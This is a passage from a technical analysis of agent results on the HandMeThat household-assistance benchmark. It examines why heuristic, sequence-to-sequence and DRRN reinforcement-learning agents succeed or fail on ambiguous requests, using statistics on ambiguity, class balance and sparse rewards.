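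The rule still fails 36% of the time at level 2, where any object that fits the person's words and helps with her goal is a correct answer. If she always asked for the kind of object she was partway through moving, the rule could fail only by choosing one she had already put in place. So the failures must come from that mistake or from requests for another kind of object. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum do not report how many there were of each.

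The mistake could be common. If there are three documents in the room, one of them already in the box, and she says "Give me that," an agent that doesn't track finished work has a one in three chance of taking out the boxed document and handing it to her.

Mistakes are harder to fix when the user switches to a different kind of object. Suppose the user has put all the pencils on the table and now wants a notebook from the sofa, which also holds a hat and a bracelet. If she asks for "the one on the sofa", the agent looks for a pencil there, finds none, and has no basis for choosing among the other objects. If she says "Give me that" instead, it brings her one of the pencils she has just put away.

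Someone who knew the 25 possible tasks could do much better. Only one of them, organising a file cabinet, involves writing tools, and the other half of that task is putting paper products in the cabinet, so the notebook is the obvious choice. The human participants knew what tasks to expect, which may partly explain their lead at level 2. The heuristic agent can't make this inference because it knows only which objects she has touched. The later models that beat it on ambiguous requests were trained on examples from which they could learn which kinds of object belong to the same task.

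## The sequence-to-sequence agent trained on demonstrations

The Seq2Seq agent also learned from examples, 8,000 training episodes in the first edition and about 104,500 in the second, but it succeeded less often than the rule at every level of both editions. Ambiguity does not seem to explain this gap, because the agent was furthest behind the rule on requests with no ambiguity. The agent's success rates were lowest on the most ambiguous requests, but the rule's success rates also fell as requests got more ambiguous.

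### How the agent reads the room and writes an action

At each step, the network receives two texts and writes the agent's next action, such as "pick up document 2". The task text contains the person's earlier actions and her request, and it stays the same for the whole episode. The other text starts with a description of the room and grows with each action the agent takes and each response from the environment.

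Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum largely copied the network's design from an earlier test of household agents, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe in *ALFWorld*. In that design, each word starts out as a list of 768 numbers from BERT, an existing language model. Training leaves these numbers alone and adjusts the layers above them, which boil each word down to 64 numbers that also reflect the words around it. The network then compares every word $i$ in the record with every word $j$ in the task text:

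$$S_{ij} = w \cdot [\,h_i;\; g_j;\; h_i \odot g_j\,].$$

Here $h_i$ and $g_j$ are the lists of numbers that represent the two words, $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, the semicolons join lists end to end, and $w$ is a set of learned weights. The scores determine how much each word of the task text affects the network's representation of each word in the record.

This kind of matching suits ALFWorld, where a typical command is "put a hot potato on the countertop" and the word "potato" directly matches the potatoes. HandMeThat's task text is much longer and names everything the person has touched. In the "dusty one" example, document 2 matches the word "document" in her earlier actions and the word "dusty" in her request, so the network could learn something like the hand-written rule. But box 0 also matches two words, so the network has to learn from examples that people rarely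 ask for the box they are filling.

It then writes the action one word at a time. For each possible next word $y$, it mixes two probabilities:

$$P(y) = s\,P_{\text{vocab}}(y) + (1-s)\,P_{\text{copy}}(y).$$

The first covers every word in the network's vocabulary, and the second covers only words in its input. The network computes a new balance $s$, between 0 and 1, for each word. Copying matters most for object numbers. The "2" in "document 2" identifies an object only within this room, and the room's description contains dozens of other 2s.

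The agent composes its actions in words instead of choosing them from a list. *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (2021) points out that in ALFWorld any string of words counts as an action, so the number of possible actions is unlimited and training is difficult. HandMeThat's environment returns "You can't do that" or "I can't understand" when a command is unusable.

### What the demonstrations teach

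Most of the planner's demonstrations are four or five actions long. The four actions for the dusty document are "move to sofa", "pick up document 2", "move to human" and "give document 2 to human". Of these fifteen words, only three, "sofa" and the first "document 2", depend on working out what she wants. Ten others are the same in almost any delivery of this kind, and the remaining two repeat the name of the object the robot has just picked up.

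A network that has learned only the routine therefore gets most of the words right, but a delivery succeeds only if all three remaining choices are correct. If the network got each choice right two thirds of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed in $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, of episodes. Its level 1 success rate in the second edition is also about 30%.

The demonstrations also contain no mistakes, so the agent never sees how to recover from one. It has 40 actions in which to try again, but when it succeeds, it takes about four actions on average, so it almost never succeeds on a second attempt.

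Shridhar and colleagues measured how much this kind of training can lower an agent's success rate. They trained the same network in two ways on ALFWorld's six types of household task. With behaviour cloning, it succeeded in 10% of test tasks in familiar rooms and 9% in new ones. With DAgger, in which the learner acts for itself and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, the rates were 19% and 22%. When the DAgger-trained agent could also try alternative wordings after a failed action, they rose to 40% and 37%.

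ALFWorld's commands name the object and the place, so ambiguity does not explain the cloned network's poor results there. It succeeded on only 9% of its training tasks, which means it had not just memorised them. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum used the cloned version for HandMeThat. DAgger might help less there, because ALFWorld's tasks are longer and leave more room for error, with agents having to search rooms and heat or clean things.

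### The gap at each level

These are the agent's success rates with the whole room described, and how far they fall short of the rule's.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq agent, first edition | 22.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Gap to heuristic agent, in points | 72.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| Seq2Seq agent, second edition | 30.4% | 28.8% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Gap to heuristic agent, in points | 69.6 | 35.2 | 26.4 | 14.4 |

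The gap between the network and the heuristic agent is by far the widest at level 1, at about 70 points in both editions, though it should be smallest there if ambiguity were the main cause. In the second edition it shrinks at every level, to about 14 points at level 4, while in the first it is narrowest at level 3. Level 1 commands are unambiguous, so the network must be failing to find the object they describe or to fetch it correctly. The heuristic agent's logical formula and planner handled most of that work.

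The gap narrows partly because the rule succeeds in only 29.2% of level 4 episodes in the second edition. Even if the network never succeeded, the gap there could not exceed 29.2 points.

A rough calculation gets around this problem. Suppose that the network interpreted requests exactly as well as the rule, but bungled the same share of them at every level. Its success rate at level $k$ would then be

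$$p_k = q\,h_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the rule's success rate and $q$ is the share of requests that the network does not bungle. In the first edition, level 1 gives $q = 22.4/94.9$, or about 0.24. The formula then predicts success rates of 6.6%, 2.8% and 4.2% at the other levels. The real figures are slightly higher, at 6.8%, 4.0% and 5.5%, so the network's extra failures on ambiguous requests need no explanation beyond the ones that already hurt it at level 1.

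In the second edition, the same method predicts 19.5%, 11.9% and 8.9%. The network did clearly better than predicted at levels 2 and 4, though a few common and easy goals probably inflated its level 2 result. Ambiguous requests were therefore not its weak point relative to the rule. This does not prove that it interpreted requests as well as the rule did, because the share it carried out badly may have varied by level.

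Lack of practice with unambiguous (level 1) requests does not seem to fully explain the network's failures on them, so grounding and action may still be to blame. In the first edition, about a quarter of the training episodes were at level 1, yet the network failed on 78% of such requests in the test. It had less practice in the second edition, where only 3,620 training episodes, or about 3.5%, are at level 1.

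### Giving the agent the goal or the subgoal

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum trained one agent that received the subgoal as a hint and another that received the person's overall goal, both written as logical formulas. These results are again for the fully observable setting.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, no hint | 22.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| First edition, with goal | 17.9% | 10.4% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
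| First edition, with subgoal | 25.9% | 13.2% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| Second edition, no hint | 30.4% | 28.8% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Second edition, with goal | 26.0% | 34.8% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Second edition, with subgoal | 69.1% | 67.2% | 30.4% | 31.6% |

In the first edition, the subgoal is the exact description of what the robot has to do, so an agent that has it faces no ambiguity at any level. The hint more than tripled the success rate at level 3, from 4.0% to 14.0%, so uncertainty about what the person wanted had caused some of the failures. But even with the hint, the agent failed in about 85% of episodes at levels 2 to 4.

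These levels stayed harder than level 1 even after the ambiguity was gone, possibly because of the types of request. About 68% of level 1 test requests are for the robot to bring something, compared with 33% to 47% at the other levels. Most of the rest are for it to move something, so the agent also has to get the destination right.

The second edition's results are harder to interpret because "subgoal" also names a new label in that edition for part of the person's goal, such as "all the documents are in a box". The label identifies the kind of object she is dealing with but not which document she wants. Wan, Wu and colleagues call the label the subgoal and the specific request the robot's task. The HandMeThat paper does not specify which of the two the network received in the second edition.

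The scores fit the new label better. At levels 1 and 2, her words and the relevant part of her goal are enough to identify a correct object, and the agent succeeded about 68% of the time. At levels 3 and 4, the label still leaves several candidates, and the agent succeeded only about 31% of the time. If the hint had been the exact description, all four levels would have been unambiguous, and something else would have to explain such a large drop. A shortage of training examples can't explain it, since level 3 has seven times as many as level 1.

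If this reading is right, the label gave the network roughly the same information that the rule derives from the person's earlier actions, which is the kind of object she is busy with. With the label, the network roughly matched the rule at level 2 (67.2% against 64.0%) and level 4 (31.6% against 29.2%), but it was still behind at level 3 and about 31 points behind at level 1.

The jump at level 1, where an ideal listener would not have needed the hint, is the most informative result. With the hint, the network could find an object in a long description, copy its number and deliver it in more than two thirds of these episodes. Without the hint, it usually failed to get from the request to the right object. A request can be unambiguous without naming the object. "The one on the shelf" is clear if only one thing is on the shelf, but the network has to combine a place with a list of contents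 to find it. A formula that contains the word "document" gives the network a noun to match against the list.

When the agent could see only its current location, the same hint made almost no difference at level 1. The agent succeeded 29.8% of the time with the hint and 30.4% without it. This makes sense if the hint works as a search term, since the agent had no full list to search.

The experiment can't show why the hint helped. The formula might have helped because it supplied a noun, because it was shorter than the history of the human's actions, or because logical notation is more regular than English. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum don't report the obvious control, which is to give the network the request itself as a formula, as the heuristic agent received it. A large improvement would mean that the English wording was the obstacle.

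Telling the agent the overall goal helped much less. At level 2, an ideal listener that knew the goal would always succeed, but the agent succeeded 34.8% of the time with the goal, up from 28.8% without it. Failing to infer the goal therefore cannot be the main reason it did badly at level 2, unless it couldn't use the goal formula. That is possible, because a goal can list four kinds of object and the agent still has to work out which one the speaker wants now.

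Some of these differences could be due to chance. All the second edition's rates at levels 2 to 4 are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test episodes per level, and the level 1 rates fit the 181 episodes in the test set. With samples of this size, two versions of the agent can easily differ by six to nine points by chance. The goal hint's effects at levels 1 and 2 fall within that range, but its gains of about ten points at levels 3 and 4 are probably real.

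### The explanations that Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum offer

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum suggest several reasons for the sequence-to-sequence agent's poor results apart from the heuristic agent's extra information, including the enormous number of possible goals. The same request in a similar room may call for different objects depending on what the person is doing, so examples that look alike can have different answers. This surely makes ambiguous requests harder to learn. It is less convincing as the main explanation, because the agent did badly even when its input included the goal, and because an unambiguous request has the same answer whatever the goal is.

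They also suspect that the network learned "spurious contexts", irrelevant details that happened to accompany the right answer in training. With about 230 objects scattered around each room, such coincidences are bound to occur. If several training episodes had soap in the pool and a correct answer on the sofa, the network might learn to go to the sofa whenever it reads about soap in the pool. One check would be to move the irrelevant objects and see whether the agent's choice changed. The published results don't include this check or the agent's success rate on the training episodes, which would point to coincidences that don't carry over if it were high while the test rate was low.

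Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum base their case for limited network capacity on a result from the first edition, in which the agent did slightly better when it saw less of the room. It succeeded in 25.5% of cases at level 1 and 10.4% at level 2 with only its current location visible, compared with 22.4% and 6.8% with everything described. They explain that the total size of the network was the same in both settings. The fully observable version had to use a separate part of the network for the long description, which left half as many parameters for other information, such as the objects nearby.

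The evidence for this is weak. The supplement gives error bars of less than one point, but they measure variation across three training runs, not the sampling error from using only about 250 test episodes per level. A three-point difference is about eight episodes. The second edition shows no consistent advantage either way. In the partially observable setting, the agent scores 30.4%, 31.2%, 16.4% and 12.0%, close to its results with the whole room described.

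More strikingly, without a hint the network gained almost nothing from a full description of what was where, though people in the first edition did much better when they could see everything. A shorter text may also be easier to learn from, whatever the size of the network. *Tackling AlfWorld with Action Attention and Common Sense from Language Models* describes an agent that used a language model's general knowledge to hide some of the objects in the observations, and it reports a success rate 50% above the baseline. That agent also had a new way of choosing actions, so the gain can't be credited to the shorter observations alone.

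The result from a plain transformer is a better reason to blame the design. Wan, Wu and colleagues trained it on the second edition, with a more compact description of the room and a list of valid actions, and it reached 77.7% at level 1.

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum note that the agent's successes take about the same number of actions at every level, possibly because it has memorised a fixed routine for fetching things. The action counts in the second edition support this. The heuristic agent succeeded in every level 1 episode, averaging 4.2 actions. An ordinary fetch takes four actions and opening a closed container adds one more, so at least 20% of the episodes probably involved opening something. The network's successes averaged 4.0 actions, which suggests that it rarely succeeded in episodes with a closed container. With the subgoal hint, its average rose to 4.2.

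The routine also explains how the agent behaved when it could see only its current location. The planner that produced the demonstrations always knew where everything was, so it never had to search. In the second edition, the agent's successful runs took about half as many actions as people's, so it must have gone straight to the right place, perhaps because the request named the place or because the person making the request had just been there.

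Memorising the routine does not limit the agent much by itself. An agent that could never open a container but always chose the right object would still succeed in most level 1 episodes, perhaps as many as 80%. The network succeeded in 30.4%, so in most of its failures it probably had the right sequence of actions but chose the wrong place, object or number.

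## How ambiguous examples and common goals shape what is learned

The Seq2Seq agent's wrong choices could come partly from its training examples, since episodes that look alike can have different right answers. The training formula determines what a network trained to copy the answers learns from these conflicting examples, and it also gives a limit on how often any guess can be right.

### Learning from conflicting examples

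Let $x$ be everything the agent reads (the room, the person's earlier actions and her request) and let $y$ be the object she wants. If $x$ does not settle her goal $G$, the right answer varies from one episode to the next, with probabilities

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_G p(G \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, G).$$

Each goal contributes its own answer, weighted by how often that goal goes with that input. Statisticians call this a mixture.

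The training penalty in behaviour cloning goes by the name of cross-entropy. If the network gives answer $y$ the probability $q(y \mid x)$, its average penalty on input $x$ is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data. The divergence $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, so training pushes the network towards the mixture. With enough data and a flexible enough design, the network will get very close to it.

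Suppose a shelf holds a book and a lamp, and the person says, "Give me the one on the shelf." In 70% of the training episodes with this input, she is packing books and wants the book. In the other 30%, she is putting up decorations and wants the lamp. The trained network gives the book a probability of 70% and the lamp 30%. If it always acts on the more probable answer, it always brings the book.

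The agent then succeeds in 70% of new episodes that resemble the training data. If a tester makes the two goals equally common, the agent's success rate falls to 50%. It succeeds in none of the lamp episodes, even though nearly a third of its training examples were about lamps and it assigns the lamp the correct probability. A million more examples would only make its estimate of the 70% more precise.

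Ambiguity lowers accuracy more here than the same amount of random error would. Suppose the book is always the right answer, but 30% of the demonstrations mistakenly fetch one of ten other objects, chosen at random. The network assigns the book a probability of 70% and each of the others 3%, so it still brings the book and is right every time. HandMeThat's demonstrations have no such errors because the planner that produces them has access to the person's goal, but the network's input may not include that information.

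Extra labels that explain the person's purpose could supply the information missing from ambiguous examples, if the labels are good. *Act with Intent* (2026) describes INDI, a method that trains a robot to match both an expert's actions and a target representing the intent behind them. A vision-language model provides the target. When that model represented physical behaviour poorly, its targets varied little between examples, and the robot did worse than one trained on the actions alone. INDI also can't represent several possible objectives at once when the situation is ambiguous. A network that writes text can at least assign a probability to each possible object, such as the book or the lamp.

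The person's earlier actions usually provide some evidence about her goal. Suppose they are twice as likely if she wants the lamp as if she wants the book. The odds for the book then fall from 70:30 to 70:60, and the network still brings the book. It switches to the lamp only when the evidence favours the lamp by more than 7 to 3. This is sensible as long as the book remains the more common goal. The heuristic agent chooses based on what she has handled, regardless of how often people pursue each goal.

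HandMeThat furnishes every room at random, so the same input almost never occurs twice. The formula is therefore more useful when $x$ stands for whatever the network retains of the text. If the network doesn't register whether she was putting away pencils or notebooks, episodes that differ only in that detail are the same input to it. A request that is clear to a careful reader can thus be ambiguous for a network that misses details, and the network will choose the most common answer whether the ambiguity comes from the request or from what it missed.

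This matters most at level 1, where a network that processes the request correctly has no conflict to average over. If mixtures contributed to the Seq2Seq agent's failures on those requests, the mixtures came from how it processed the text.

### The limit on guessing

With one attempt, the best an agent can do is choose the most probable answer. Averaged over all inputs, its success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y p(y \mid x)\right].$$

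No agent with the same information can do better on average, whether a person wrote its rule or it learned the rule from data. An agent that instead draws its answer at random from the mixture does worse. It would succeed $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time with the book and the lamp.

The formula assumes that only one object is right. If several would do, the agent should choose the object most likely to be acceptable, but copying an expert can lead it to choose another. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she wants a book, with three equally good books in different places, and a 40% chance that she wants the coat on the bed. Fetching any of the books would succeed 60% of the time. But if the expert fetches each book equally often, each book's location appears in 20% of the demonstrations and the bed appears in 40%. A network that writes "move to" and then the most probable next word goes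 to the bed, and succeeds 40% of the time. Whether this lowered the Seq2Seq agent's success rate depends on how evenly the planner spread its choices, which Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum do not report.

The limit for the whole test also differs from the limit at each hardness level, because the levels depend on what the person means, which the agent isn't told. Suppose the sofa holds only a dusty book and a clean book, and she asks for "the one on the sofa". In 80% of such episodes she would take either, in 10% she wants the dusty one, and in 10% she wants the clean one. Bringing the dusty book therefore works 90% of the time. HandMeThat's definitions put the episodes in which either book will do at level 1 and the rest at level 4, although the agent reads identical text in all of them. Bringing the dusty book succeeds in 100% of the level 1 episodes but only 50% of the level 4 episodes. Level 4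 is hard partly because it collects the episodes in which a sensible guess is likely to be wrong.

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum do not calculate the limit for HandMeThat, but the success rate of any agent with a single attempt gives a rough lower bound on it. Wan, Wu and colleagues later trained a model to predict what the person wants before acting. It succeeded in 74.0% of level 2 episodes in the second edition, compared with 28.8% for the Seq2Seq agent. Missing information can't explain this 45-percentage-point difference, because the later model lacked that information too.

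### Easy goals and common goals

An agent's success rate is an average over goals,

$$S = \sum_g w_g s_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of test episodes with goal $g$ and $s_g$ is the agent's success rate on them. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum examined the Seq2Seq agent's output in the second edition and found that it did well on only a small number of goals. They add that they did not make the goals equally common at each level, and that level 2 contains many tasks with relatively "simple" goals.

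To see how much this could matter, suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on five of the 25 goals and 5% of the time on the other 20.

| Share of episodes with the five easy goals | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 20% (all goals equally common) | 22.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% |

The agent is the same in every row. The range is about as wide as the real gap between the Seq2Seq agent's 28.8% at level 2 and 12.8% at level 3. A different mix of goals could therefore, in principle, produce that whole gap even if the agent handled ambiguity equally well at both levels. It could also explain why the agent beat the 19.5% projected for level 2 from its level 1 failures. With these invented rates, 11 more percentage points of easy goals would account for the difference.

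The definitions of the levels help explain why simple goals would be common at level 2. If the speaker is putting all the notebooks on a shelf, almost every useful object is a notebook, so her words and her goal together usually make clear which object she wants. If she is storing groceries, "the one on the table" might be a fruit or a vegetable, and both would help. Those requests are more likely to fall at level 3 or 4. The levels therefore differ in the kind of goal as well as the kind of ambiguity, and a drop from one level to the next reflects both.

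Class imbalance means that some answers have far fewer training examples than others. The second edition appears to avoid this problem. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum report about 5,000 episodes for each goal template, so no template should be short of examples overall.

Some templates can produce many more distinct goals than others. "Moving boxes to storage" has no blanks to fill in, so if the templates are equally common, roughly 4,200 training episodes share the same goal. "Storing the groceries" needs one of 12 fruits, one of five proteins and two of eight vegetables, which makes 1,680 versions with an average of 2.5 training episodes each. That is very little for a network that relies on particular words appearing together, though it would be plenty for one that can transfer what it learns about carrots to radishes.

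The object list suggests that a goal may also be easy if its objects always start in the same place. Tiles and plywood always start in the pool, and two of the 25 templates, "bringing in wood" and "laying tile floors", consist of moving one of them to the floor. A room has at most three of each. Once the person has moved a tile, no more than two are left in the pool, and a network that has memorised "move to pool" and "pick up tile" only has to get the number right. By contrast, a book could be in the cabinet, on the sofa, on the bed or inside a package. The paper doesn't name the goals on which the agent did well, so these may or may not be among them.

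The numbers needed to settle the question are also missing. The supplement refers to a table of episodes by goal and level, but the table's number is left as "xxx" and there is no such table. The project page by Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum links to the dataset but gives no counts. Simon-Wan's *FISER*, the code for the later model, processes the second edition one goal at a time, with goals numbered 0 to 24, so anyone with the data files could count the episodes fairly easily.

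Hosseynzadeh and colleagues used a goal-balanced sample for language models, which avoids the problem, but four episodes per goal at each level are too few to tell which goals an agent can handle. An agent that succeeds half the time on a goal would fail all four episodes one time in sixteen.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies an extreme case of this imbalance in robotics. It trains robot models only on recordings of an arm pressing a red button, with green and blue buttons also on the table, and then asks for green or blue. A model that ignored the words could fit the recordings perfectly but would fail every test request. The paper proposes keeping the same recordings and adding training in locating the named target in the first image.

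A habit of this kind can also develop in a model that has learned several tasks. *DeRail* (2026) changes a robot's instruction partway through a run, from moving a bowl to turning on a stove. In one run the robot finished moving the bowl anyway, and in another it drifted towards the bowl. At some points, four different instructions produced nearly identical movements. The mixture formula may explain this. If an arm already reaching for the bowl nearly always went on to move it in training, then $p(G \mid x)$ assigns almost all the probability to moving the bowl, and the new instruction has to outweigh a very strong prior.

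### What the training shares could explain

The hardness levels are themselves unevenly represented in the second edition's training set, whereas the first edition's was almost perfectly balanced.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, training episodes | 1,987 | 2,014 | 1,975 | 2,024 |
| First edition, share | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| Second edition, training episodes | 3,620 | 70,583 | 25,488 | 4,804 |
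| Second edition, share | 3.5% | 67.5% | 24.4% | 4.6% |

Cross-entropy is an average over examples, so mistakes at level 1 have little influence on training in the second edition. A network too small to learn every pattern would get a lower loss by fitting the ones that help at level 2. This may partly explain why the Seq2Seq agent's success rate rose by 22 percentage points at level 2 between the editions but by only 8 at level 1.

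Each level's share of the examples is a poor general explanation for the agent's success rates. Level 1 has the smallest share in the second edition but the agent's highest success rate. Level 3 has more than five times as many examples as level 4, yet the agent did no better on it. The number of level 1 examples also rose between the editions, from 1,987 to 3,620, even as their share fell. The levels also share skills, since an ambiguous episode still gives the network practice in finding and delivering an object.

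A network can learn to follow unambiguous requests from a dataset in which they are rare. The best evidence is that the plain transformer of Wan, Wu and colleagues reached 77.7% at level 1 with the same training set, though its tidier input may have helped.

### Separating the causes of the improvement

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum suggest that the Seq2Seq agent improved because of more data and less ambiguity. Both explanations are reasonable, but so much else changed between the editions that the scores can't show how much each contributed.

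The heuristic agent's scores give only a rough idea of how much easier the test became, because the new goals suit its hand-written rule particularly well. At level 3, the Seq2Seq agent's success rate was 33% of the heuristic agent's in both editions, so it improved proportionally no more than an agent that learns nothing. At level 2, that ratio rose from 24% to 45%, so something besides the easier test probably helped too, perhaps the extra data or the large number of simple goals.

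Wan, Wu and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. To compare their model with an earlier method, they also tested it on first-edition episodes, keeping only "bring me" requests and goals that appear in the second edition.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second edition | 89.0% | 74.0% | 52.3% | 42.7% |
| First edition, matching goals and requests | 89.7% | 63.0% | 28.3% | 40.7% |

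Even with the same model, set of goals and type of request, the first edition was much harder at level 3 but no harder at level 1. This fits the change in where the person stops, which makes no difference when her words are already clear. The rates appear to be averages of three runs on 100 episodes per level. If so, the drop of 11 percentage points at level 2 could be chance, but the drop of 24 points at level 3 probably is not.

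The comparison has weaknesses. The model learned from second-edition episodes, so it may just have adapted to people who stop at helpful moments. The mix of goals within each level may also have differed. Because the training data stayed the same, the test doesn't measure how much the extra data helped.

Because a program generates HandMeThat's episodes, a researcher could separate the effect of more data from the effect of the stopping rule by training the same network on four datasets: a small and a large one with the old rule, and a small and a large one with the new rule. All four would need the same goals, type of request and mix of levels. The researcher would test every trained network on the same episodes, with each goal equally common. The results would also show whether extra data helps only when the person's actions are informative.

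In a simpler experiment using only the existing data, a researcher could cut the second edition's training set to the first edition's size, about 120 episodes per goal template or 3,000 in total, and retrain the Seq2Seq agent. If the agent still succeeded in nearly 29% of level 2 episodes, the extra data had made little difference. A fall towards the first edition's 6.8% would suggest that the amount of data was the main cause of the improvement.

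## The reinforcement-learning agent that almost never succeeded

DRRN, which learns by trial and error, did far worse than the Seq2Seq agent. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum report that in the first edition, when the agent received a description of the whole room, its success rate was 0.13% at levels 1, 2 and 3 and zero at level 4. It never succeeded when it could see only its current location, or in the second edition.

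The 0.13% figures are averages over three training runs, each with about 250 test episodes per level. One success in those 750 or so episodes is 0.13%, so the agent seems to have completed three requests in about 3,000 attempts across all levels. An agent that chose valid actions at random did about as well in the same setting, with 0.1% at level 2 and zero at the other levels. Ambiguity can't be the main cause of this result, because DRRN did just as badly at level 1.

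### How the agent scores an action

He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, introduced DRRN for text games that offer the player a short list of choices. One network turns the description of the situation $s$ into a list of numbers $h_s$, and a second network turns the words of an action $a$ into another list, $h_a$. The score is usually their inner product,

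$$Q(s,a) = h_s \cdot h_a,$$

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Because the second network reads the action's words, it can score actions it has never seen. When two people reworded the choices in one game, the trained agent's average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5.

HandMeThat uses a later version that replaces the inner product with further network layers. The agent reads the environment's last response, a description of its current location, what it is holding, and the task text, which includes the person's actions and her request. It then scores each of the 15 to 30 actions valid at that moment, so unlike the Seq2Seq agent, it never has to compose a command.

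After each action, the agent receives a reward $r$ and finds itself in a new situation $s'$. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The score of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted score of the best action that can follow it.

The request for the dusty document, for example, needs four actions, with a reward of 100 for success and $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving to the sofa should score 72.9, picking up the document 81, moving to the person 90, and giving her the document 100. The agent learns these values from the last action backwards, because the first three actions bring no reward and take their value from the action that follows.

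If the agent never reaches the reward, there is no reward to pass back to earlier actions. A network that scores every action as zero then has an error of zero, so training doesn't change it. Subtracting a point for each action doesn't help either, since an equal penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

### Four right actions in a row

With 20 valid actions at each step, the chance of producing one particular sequence of four at random is

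$$\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{160{,}000}.$$

With 15 valid actions the chance is about 1 in 51,000, and with 30 it is 1 in 810,000. An episode lasts 40 actions, so the sequence could start at any of 37 points, which improves the odds to roughly 1 in 4,300 per episode. The true odds are a little better because the robot can look around or make a harmless detour between the right actions. This rough estimate fits the random agent's near-zero success rate.

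Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum blame DRRN's failure mainly on this problem, but they don't say how long they trained it. In the text-game study this version of DRRN comes from, the agent had 1.6 million interactions per game. The same number on HandMeThat would give it at least 40,000 episodes and about nine successes by chance, nearly all in different rooms with different objects.

Nine successes are probably too few for the agent to learn from. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the agent has to switch to another. Their method compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and the agent can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when about 35 such groups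 were expected, and a 10% chance when about ten were. These thresholds don't apply directly to DRRN, which can learn from a stored success many times, but they give a sense of scale.

One remedy is to add easier problems to training. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that this worked for a language model that had never solved its task, while the other methods tested left the reward at zero. HandMeThat's level 1 requests would not be easy enough, because the robot still needs about four correct actions before it receives any reward.

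### Learning from demonstrations alone

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum tried two fixes. The first was to train DRRN only on the expert demonstrations. These all end in a reward, so the agent no longer had to find one by chance. The training error fell quickly, but the success rate was 0% at every level of both editions.

The agent had learned to overvalue actions that often came last in the demonstrations, just before the reward, such as putting something down, heating it or cooling it. It gave these actions high scores everywhere because the demonstrations never included putting down the wrong object or putting the right one in the wrong place. In tests it picked things up and immediately put them down again. It also kept going to the refrigerator and the microwave, where it could cool and heat things.

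The mistake also spreads to earlier actions through the $\max$ in the error formula. Suppose the robot has just picked up the dusty document at the sofa. The best next action, moving to the person, has a value of 90, so picking up the document should score 81. But putting the document back on the sofa is also a valid action. If the network wrongly scores that at 100, the target for picking up the document rises to 90. Training on the data doesn't correct the wrong score, because no demonstration includes putting the document back.

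The Seq2Seq agent got further with the same sort of demonstrations, and behaviour cloning has some protection against this mistake. The probabilities it assigns to actions must add up to 1, so making the expert's action more likely makes the alternatives less likely, even if no demonstration shows them failing. DRRN's scores have no such constraint, so an untested action can keep a high score indefinitely.

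Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum suggest Conservative Q-Learning, which keeps scores low for actions missing from the data, but did not try it. Their diagnosis also fits the first edition better than the second. In the second, every request is to bring something, and demonstrations should end with handing it over. An agent that overvalued handing things over would give the person one object after another and should occasionally hand over the right one by chance, but this agent never succeeded.

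### Rewarding each correct step

The second repair was reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress. The agent received an extra $10i$ points for taking the $i$-th action of the demonstration if it had also taken all the earlier ones. In a four-step task, the bonuses were 10, 20, 30 and 40.

This should have made exploration much easier. An agent acting at random has a 1 in 20 chance of earning the first bonus. If it mastered each step before looking for the next, it would need about 20 tries per step for a single request, or 80 in all, instead of 160,000. But the success rate was still 0%, even though the agent often got the first or second action right.

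Rare rewards therefore don't fully explain the failure. The bonuses may have been too strict. After a single departure from the demonstration, the agent could earn no more bonuses in that episode, even if it corrected itself or was fetching an equally good object. The agent may also have learned the right actions for its training rooms without learning how to find them in a new one. Its success rate in the training rooms would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum conclude that HandMeThat needs a better way of combining imitation with reinforcement learning.

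### The text games where DRRN beat a hand-written agent

DRRN had done much better earlier, clearly beating the other Q-learning networks in both games that He and colleagues used. One game gave the player at most four choices at a time, and the other at most nine. The researchers also scored every ending, from −20 for the worst to 20 or 30 for the best, so the agent learned something even from a bad playthrough.

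HandMeThat took its version of DRRN from *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Jericho, a collection of text adventures for testing agents. The paper compared DRRN with NAIL, a competition-winning program that uses hand-written rules to map the game and decide which actions are possible, with some help from a language model (*NAIL*, 2019). Averaged over more than 30 games, DRRN earned 10.7% of the available points, NAIL 4.9% and a random agent 1.8%.

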